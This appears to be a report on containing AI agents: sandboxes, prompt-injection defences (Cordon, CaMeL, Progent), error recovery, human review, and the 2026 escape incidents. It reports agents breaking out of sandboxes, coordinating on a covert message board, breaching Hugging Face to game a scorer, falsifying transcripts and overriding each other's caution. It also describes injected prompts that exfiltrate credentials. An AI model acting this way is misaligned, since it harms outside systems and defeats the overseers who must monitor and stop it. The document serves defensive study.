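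An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why it helps to keep credentials out of an agent's reach. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmless-looking prompt that also told it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic work in such a case.

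### Sandboxes and virtual machines

In a simple sandbox, the operating system checks each file or network connection the agent tries to open against a list of what the agent may use. A virtual machine isolates the agent further by simulating a whole computer with its own operating system and files. The agent sees only the folders on the user's computer that the user has shared with it.

Anthropic isolates its products to different degrees. Claude's chat site runs code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. Claude Code works on the user's own computer, but its sandbox lets it write only in the project folder and blocks the network by default. This sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent needs less supervision when it can do less damage. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine because its users often cannot judge whether a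 technical command is safe.

A sandbox does not protect what is inside it, so Claude could still ruin every file in a shared folder. Permitted connections also weaken the limit on damage. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, and an outside researcher reported that a planted file could make Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic writes that the sandbox had "worked perfectly", but the data still got out. Anthropic now treats permission to contact an address as permission to use everything available there.

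Isolating an agent can also make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. When the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, any failure at startup made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that controls the agent outside, while the code the agent runs stayed in the virtual machine. The virtual machine also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers.

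### Holding back outward effects

Software can hold back an agent's irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until it has checked them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, a system that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction, like a bank transfer that either goes through completely or leaves both accounts unchanged. Changes to files go into a temporary copy that only the agent can see, while emails, payments and other outward actions wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which earlier results influenced each action. It then checks everything together and applies the changes, discards them or asks a person to approve a particular action.

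Checking the whole task can reveal dangers that checking each step alone would miss. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message could reveal the key. Cordon can also cap losses across the whole task. In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed, so Cordon discarded the deletions.

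The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An unprotected agent carried out a forbidden action in all of them. Defences adapted from existing methods stopped 14 of these actions in time, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The test favours Cordon because its developers designed the tasks around risks its rules address, and those rules also define what counts as a violation. Even on similar tasks, Cordon's true miss rate could still be about 6% despite its perfect score on these 45.

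The risky tasks took about 22% longer with approvals included. The success rate did not fall on samples of harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks. But Cordon controls only the actions that pass through it, so an unsupported plugin could cause effects that Cordon cannot hold back. Some tasks also cannot wait for a final check. For example, if the retailer's agent needs a supplier's reply to continue, Cordon has to release the first email before the task is finished.

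### CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model sees only the user's request and trusted information, such as tool descriptions, and writes a program that sets out which tools to call. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against the company's policies before running it.

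For the retailer, the program might open each email, ask the second model for the new address and write it to the customer's record. A planted instruction to forward the customer list would do nothing, because no step in the program sends email. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan. The text can still influence which planned branch the program follows and what values it uses, so a planted email could supply a false address. Policies can block some misuse of data, for example by forbidding the agent to email private data to anyone not authorised to read it.

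Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with and without these policies. With the policies, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent that used the model MiMo-v2.5. Two other attacks succeeded on a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The agent had written a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, so the fixed plan no longer restricted the attacker.

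CaMeL's software can also fall short of its design. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby's team found that the interpreter can label a value as trusted even when untrusted text influenced it.

CaMeL substantially reduces the share of tasks that agents complete, though less so for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents shared. Using CaMeL for every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because an agent using CaMeL has to write its program before it gets any results, and cannot add a step if a result shows that one is needed.

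A simpler rule can give a similar guarantee. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that an agent is protected if, once it reads any untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool a planted instruction could call. The proof assumes that each planted instruction makes only one call. The rule would also prevent the retailer's agent from updating any record after opening its first email.

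### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent does not extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

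The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planning model processed the instruction as part of a trusted request and added the email to its plan. A policy on outgoing data might have blocked the email, but the researchers ran the agents without one. They also proved that the guarantee can fail in any hierarchy of such agents if even one tool returns untrusted text and the agents can freely pass results to one another.

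In a larger test with 949 attacks per model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. In each attack that still succeeded, one agent passed untrusted text to another as a trusted instruction. The team had adapted the attacks from a single-agent benchmark, so an attacker who deliberately exploited this weakness might succeed more often.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the attacks succeeded against it. It lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

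### Progent checks each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent plan as it goes but checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and can restrict how the agent uses it, for example by allowing messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether each change would allow any call that the old rules blocked. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

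Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. Between approvals, each new set of rules allows the same calls as the last or fewer:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

Planted text therefore cannot widen the agent's permissions without approval. But the initial rules may already be too broad, or someone may approve a dangerous change.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark. In these tests, the system automatically approved every rule change that gave the agent wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. The formal guarantee gives no protection against such approvals, so the results mainly measure how well a language model writes the rules. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed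 approval, which may help reviewers stay alert. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users, who approved about 93% of permission requests, paid less attention as requests became more frequent.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent barely changed how many tasks agents completed. *SecureClaw* (2026), by the developers of a rival defence, compares defences on AgentDojo. Agents completed 59 of 97 harmless tasks with Progent and 29 with CaMeL, but CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, while at least 20 succeeded against Progent. *CapLite* (2026) tests another rival defence, CapLite, on 15 models. Every other defence in the test let at least one attack through.

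Progent does not cover attacks that use only permitted actions, such as persuading a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. It also does not check what the agent writes to its user. Each rule applies to a single call, so ten payments of $499 would all pass a rule that limits each payment to $500. The retailer would still need its payment service to limit the total.

### Is sandboxing enough?

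In 2026 several agents escaped the environments meant to contain them. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (September 2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, presents himself mainly as a referee of other people's arguments.

Anthropic's experience supports relying on sandboxes, provided companies build them well. A hard limit on access works whether the risk comes from a careless user, a misbehaving model or an attacker. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up in its products, while the parts its own engineers added failed.

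One objection is that capable agents can break out. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes that using a virtual machine to contain an agent "won't work." His *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester of GPT 5.6-Cyber who concluded that a standard virtual machine has too many features an agent could attack. This evidence covers only ordinary virtual machines and models skilled at hacking, so it does not show that stronger isolation would also fail.

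Green raises a different problem, which remains even if no agent breaks out of its sandbox. Willison quotes his description of agents in separate sandboxes that changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software. Personal agents share email, chat and documents in much the same way, so a harmful instruction could spread between them like a computer worm. Blocking these channels would prevent this, but also much of the work people want the agents to do.

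A strong sandbox can cap the damage an agent does to the machine it runs on, but not the damage a group of agents does through shared services. To cap that damage, a company also needs to limit the use of those services, for example by setting a maximum for the total number of emails its agents can send each day.

### Harms that access limits cannot cap

Losses of money, files and records are easier to cap than leaks of secrets, because they are easy to count. A leaked password is only a few characters long but may give access to a whole system, and nobody can recall it from everyone who has copied it. The retailer can limit a leak only in advance, by restricting what its agent can read. If the agent can see 200 customer records a day, it can leak at most 200 a day, but the retailer cannot limit what a thief does with them.

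An agent with no tools can still cause harm if people act on its bad advice. A customer service agent might tell parents that a recalled cot is safe, for example. The retailer could limit how many customers receive such advice before someone checks it, but not how badly each of them is hurt. Similarly, a sandbox offers no protection once a developer copies the agent's faulty code out and runs it elsewhere.

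A spending limit also caps the price of an order but not the damage it can cause. A $500 limit would allow a $40 order for the wrong bolts, which could cost the retailer far more if the chairs collapse.

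## Are errors caught and undone in time?

If the furniture retailer's agent merges two customers' records by mistake, a clerk can separate them that afternoon. But if the agent has already emailed one customer's invoices to the other, separating the records won't undo the disclosure. The risk of a long run therefore depends both on how often the agent makes errors and on how quickly they are corrected.

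Wang and colleagues model this with three states. A run starts clean. At each step, an error may enter the agent's plan, memory or working files with probability q, which makes the run contaminated. At each later step, a contaminated run has a probability r of recovering, because something removes the error, and a probability b of failing irreversibly. Otherwise it stays contaminated.

A clean spell lasts 1/q steps on average. A contaminated run fails before it recovers with probability b/(r + b), so a run goes through an average of (r + b)/b clean spells before it fails. Each contaminated step carries a chance b of failure, so the contaminated steps add up to 1/b on average. Adding the clean and contaminated steps gives

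mean steps to failure = (r + b)/(bq) + 1/b

Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with q at 0.03 and b at 0.05, which are not measured values.

| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Mean steps to failure | Runs that have not failed after 100 steps | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 11% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.2 | 187 | 59% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 387 | 77% | 27% | 7% |

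Recovery makes risk accumulate more slowly but does not stop it. With r at 0.5, the average run lasts seven times as long as with no recovery, but 93% of runs still fail within 1,000 steps. The hazard rate settles at about 0.26% per step, compared with 3% without recovery, so the chance that a run survives keeps falling exponentially. Even with r at 0.95, the highest value possible when b is 0.05, the average run lasts only 687 steps.

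Lowering b, the chance of failure while an error remains, can help as much as faster recovery. With r at 0.2, halving b raises the mean from 187 steps to 340. The risk stops accumulating only if q or b is zero. If an agent cannot take any irreversible action, b is zero however many mistakes it makes.

Agents today may recover much less often than assumed in the table. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs. If that were the chance of recovering from each contamination, r would be about 0.022 and the mean only 68 steps. This is a rough comparison, because an agent can solve a task without removing every error, and a failed task is not always irreversible. The model also treats old errors as if they were as easy to remove as new ones, although old errors have had more time to spread into other files and decisions.

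### Evidence that no agent used

Agents often fail to recover from errors even when they have the information they need. In most of the 95 failed team runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the log contained evidence against the error, but agents seldom acted on it.

There was usually time to correct an error. In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the final failure was 67% of the run. In 41 of the 95 runs, an agent received contradictory evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

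In 34 runs, the agent responded after noticing a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but it never removed the error completely. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the agent soon returned to the same loop. In the three-state model, such a response does not count as recovery.

Errors that look plausible are especially easy to miss. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted tool faults. Agents reported 91% of the explicit errors but only 59% of the wrong values that looked plausible.

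Restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have fixed it in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have repeated the error. An independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs.

These figures come from labels assigned by an AI model, Claude, and Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check a sample of them. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of it in 59% of those. The origin and the decisive mistake can differ, because an error can enter before the step that makes failure certain. Nobody reran the tasks to test whether restoring the agents would have worked. The study covers only failed runs, so it cannot be used to estimate r.

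A text search, which did not depend on Claude's judgement, found that in the larger collection the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent in 26 of 58 runs by one system. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. A reviewer who saw only the answer would not have known that the agents never finished.

### What a checkpoint can restore

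A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, such as its conversation, memory and working files. Rollback means returning to that copy. It works well when the checkpoint covers everything the agent damaged, as when a coding agent has spoiled files in its own sandbox. Someone still has to choose the right checkpoint, which is difficult because even leading models rarely find the first mistake in a long run. Restoring a checkpoint saved after the mistake keeps the error, and going back further than necessary discards good work.

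Rollback does not undo effects outside the copy it restores. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Rolling the agent back would remove its false belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would keep the wrong name.

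Undoing such an effect takes a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. The agent could change the account name back, or refund a customer it had charged by mistake. Some recent systems record a compensating action for each outside change and run these actions during a rollback. But a compensating action can fail, and some effects, such as a leaked customer list, have no good remedy.

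### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Suppose the retailer's agent pays a supplier and then crashes. The software restores a checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent has no record of it and pays again. The agent can also pay twice without a rollback if the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. It sees only that the request timed out, and tries again.

Payment services usually prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each payment request. The service carries out at most one request per key, so repeating a request with the same key doesn't cause a second payment. Agents make this harder because the model writes the request again each time and may word it differently. If the software derives the key from the wording, a slight change produces a new key, and the service treats the request as a new payment. The software therefore needs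 to save the original key where a rollback won't erase it, and reuse it. Wang and colleagues cite a security study that demonstrated double payments after rollback.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a confirmation gets lost, running each task once normally and once with the fault. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. On tasks they could complete normally, they succeeded only 46.7% of the time with the fault. Simply retrying duplicated an external effect in 53.3% of trials. Idempotency keys raised the success rate from 40% to 100% on a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% on a wire transfer, but did nothing on services that ignored them. The main study used two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so its averages are a poor guide to how leading models behave.

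Better models solve part of the problem. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software releases. When an action had gone through but the confirmation was missing, the leading models almost always checked before retrying. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models.

But the leading models duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the original request was only delayed. The agent would check the account, find no payment and pay again, and then the first payment would arrive. The duplication rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

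Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. Until a delayed payment arrives, the agent sees exactly what it would see if the payment had been lost, so an agent that always retries lost payments will also retry one that is delayed long enough. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. When every service accepted idempotency keys, the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, because the agents nearly always used them.

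In 90% of the runs with a duplicate payment, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Because the agent's report would seldom reveal the second payment, the retailer would have to compare its payments with its invoices to find it.

### How much do human reviewers catch?

Most companies that use agents have relied on people to catch such errors. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the developers of 86 agent systems in regular or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most 10, and 47% said fewer than five. Human checking was also the most common way to evaluate the agents' work, used by 74% of the 31 who answered that question. The survey ran from July to October 2025 and drew heavily on the researchers' own networks, so it may not describe typical practice,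 especially now.

More frequent reviews leave less time for an error to do damage. With b at 0.05, an error made just after a review has a 40% chance of causing an irreversible failure within 10 steps and a 92% chance within 50. A better reviewer would not change these figures, because the damage comes before the next review.

Reviewing everything is expensive, so a company may want people to see only the doubtful cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much review different agents would need. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer, and any answer below a chosen confidence level went to a person.

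GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Agents with nearly the same accuracy can therefore need different amounts of supervision, depending on how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The calculation also depends on how good the reviewers are. If the system accepts a share c of the answers without review, a share a of those are right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, then

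share right overall = ca + (1 − c)h

Suppose the retailer accepts 70% of its agent's merges without review, and 90% of those are right. If a clerk decides 95% of the others correctly, 91.5% of all merges end up right. If the clerk decides only 60% correctly, the total is 81%. Chatrath and colleagues assumed a value for h, the reviewer's accuracy on the cases sent for review, rather than measuring it. It may well be lower than a reviewer's usual accuracy, because those cases tend to be difficult.

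In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

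In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect. One program, for example, ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again would not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases but failed to recognise it in five of them, much as the agents in Wang and colleagues' study sometimes had evidence and did not use it.

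Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants did better in the second half of the session, after seeing their earlier results.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the tests had failed in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a reliable agent has a drawback, since each success makes its supervisor less likely to catch the next error.

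### Approval fatigue

Asking people to approve every action can make their reviews worse, an effect that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requested commands are probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

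Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence. The website Hyrax reports that people blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because people missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic makes the classifier and has an interest in the result, but the gap is very large.

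A person who approves each command after the classifier would add little protection. If the person's misses were independent of the classifier's, the share of dangerous commands that got through would fall from 11% to 9.5%, or to about 10.5% late in a session. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge some of the most suspicious sessions, perhaps after hours of paying little attention.

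People seem to look more closely at plans than at single commands. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger, so this rate is not directly comparable to the rate for commands. Still, users may pay more attention to a few plans than to hundreds of requests to run a command.

### Longer runs with less approval

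Users are also letting agents work for longer. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the length exceeded by only one Claude Code turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to Anthropic data reported by The Decoder. The increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed along with better models.

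Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt more often. According to Anthropic figures reported by Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The share of turns that users interrupt also rises with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users appear to be watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The figures do not show whether they interrupt before the damage is done, and the two groups may also give the agent different kinds of work.

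Sometimes nobody is there to interrupt an agent while it works. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes to read in the morning. Delayed review can work for code, because a team can reject a proposed change before using it. If an agent spent the same seven hours sending emails, a reviewer could undo much less.

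*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes limiting how much each reviewer has to check. If the review queue grows too long, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Software can approve low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are irreversible, unusual or high-impact. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent and roll back its work.

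The same framework recommends planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. The retailer could measure h this way, though a small test would leave a lot of uncertainty. If its clerk caught 19 of 20 planted errors, the clerk's true catch rate could still be as low as 75%.

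## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI relied on isolation to contain the agents, monitoring to detect an escape, and staff to stop one. Each safeguard could have prevented the break-in at several points, and the published record shows fairly precisely when each failed.

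The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents could all install software from a shared internal package service, which had its own internet connection.

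### Warnings from May to July

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note, and agents began using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the activity continued.

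On 26 June, agents took over the package service with administrator rights. The next day, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' heavy use crashed the service late on 4 July. This time responders found the takeover, took the service offline, closed the flaw they had found and rebuilt the service. But the response leaders did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service went online.

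METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

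The agents were trying to cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They had already worked out the hidden data they were supposed to capture, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

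The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained passwords and keys for its live systems, read some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Some of those secrets were credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

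### Which layers held?

| Layer | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of agents from one another | Failed in May, and again after the rebuild | Agents had a new message board within two days of the restart |
| Isolation from the internet | Blocked some attempts, but failed on 26 May and 8 July | Failed 47 hours after the rebuilt service went online |
| Detection at OpenAI | Noticed the network scans on 27 June, but found the takeover only on 5 July and missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on | Nine days for the June takeover, 11 days for the July escape |
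| Response at OpenAI | Let the test continue on 27 June, repaired the service on 5 and 6 July, blocked the test on 20 July | 23 days from the June alert to the block |
| Response at Hugging Face | Cut off the agents' access on 13 July | Two days after they entered its production systems |

Isolation blocked some attempts. An agent failed to reach the internet on 8 May, and three attempts failed soon after the rebuild. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that had already broken out of its sandbox, but the agent then got around them through the package service. Flaws in that one service undid both the separation between agents and the separation from the internet, which a reliability engineer would call a common-cause failure.

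OpenAI's monitoring did not find the break-in at Hugging Face. The attack slowed on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons that METR could not establish. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI came on 19 July, and staff connected the two cases the next day.

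Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test completely the next day. It reported that the related research models were shut down by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the main one on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

It is tempting to count detection and response as two layers, but they work as one, because an alert prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. Let i be the chance that isolation fails, d the chance that the company notices in time, and s the chance that it then stops the agents in time. The chance that harm gets through is

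i × (1 − d × s)

If i is 10%, d is 99% and s is 50%, this comes to 5.05%. Perfect detection would lower it only to 5%, whereas raising s to 90% would lower it to 1.1%. OpenAI's record before the attack seems to reflect a low s more than a low d. Staff saw the message board in May and again in June, and the agents carried on both times.

The early failures may also have weakened the later layers. The research model behind most of the attack trained during the weeks when it could reach the message board and the internet. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the training runs that produced this model, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. So the openings that OpenAI left in May probably made agents more likely to look for new ones in July.

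### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had not applied the safeguards from its released products to these tests. When OpenAI later reran ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than 100-fold. A model that reviews actions before they take effect would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

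When a company runs thousands of agents, making each one 100 times less likely to break out reduces the chance of an incident by less than a hundredfold. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents and each had a 1% chance of breaking out, cutting that to 0.01% would still leave an 86% chance that at least one did. In July, one agent's message board attracted more than 50 other agents within a few hours. If one agent can show the rest a way out, the company has to prevent the first escape or stop agents from sharing how it was done.

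OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring, in which AI models read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had studied the incident and improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, an advantage they will not have with new kinds. Staff also might not have acted on an earlier alert, since OpenAI had already let one pass.

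Agents might also tamper with the records that monitors read. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors read. The two findings may refer to different records, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

### Long runs and many agents

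The incident also offers some evidence on whether longer runs are more dangerous. OpenAI gave the agents different limits on how much they could reason about a task, and those with higher limits were more likely to join the message board. Because OpenAI set the limits, the difference is less likely to be explained only by harder tasks needing more thought. But the difference doesn't show that the hazard rate rises during a run, because a constant rate would also produce it.

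Agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI now trains its models to report when a task is impossible and stop, which would have given these agents less reason to look for a way out.

Cooperation let the agents do things that none could have done alone. According to METR, some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task because the results would help the others. An agent that called itself PHASEONE plus a number sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Once agents could run code on one Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

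Other agents' messages could also override an agent's caution. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. But some agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

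### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced tighter sandboxes and monitoring on 18 August. Under its new rule for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A month later, another agent escaped containment. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that on 20 September, an agent without permitted internet access sent questions to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task. In its own report, OpenAI attributed the escape to "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". The company stopped using its most capable models and paused training again until it had closed the gap and tested the system further.

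Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the "kill switch" failed. Detection was much faster than in July, when it took 11 days, but response was again the weak part, taking five times as long as the 30 minutes in the August rule.

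Even so, a response that slow would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. In July, about 76 hours passed between the agents' first internet access after the rebuild and their first theft of secrets from Hugging Face. If OpenAI had stopped them after two hours and 45 minutes, they would have had to work about 28 times as fast to steal any secrets before then. This holds only if the monitors would have recognised the July escape as quickly, and if stopping one run would have been enough when thousands were under way.

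The known incidents may not be all of them. On 16 September, OpenAI published six new safety incidents and a new process for staff to report problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Kahn writes that by late September the company had acknowledged dozens more cases in which its agents acted without permission on the internet. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. The research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's questions about this.

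### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed

Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

Anthropic's four cases were simpler failures of isolation, because they began with a configuration error and no agent had to break out. Anthropic writes that one outside partner built all four tests, so a single mistake by that partner may explain every case. In the UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, the testers allowed internet access on purpose. This was AISI's usual practice in hacking tests at the time, but Anthropic reports that it no longer is.

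Detection was slower at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic announced three of its four cases on 30 July, after searching its old logs. That search missed the fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting logs to share with METR. Anthropic blames the incidents partly on the set-up, but also on "motivated reasoning" by the models and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

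### Chained openings or badly run tests?

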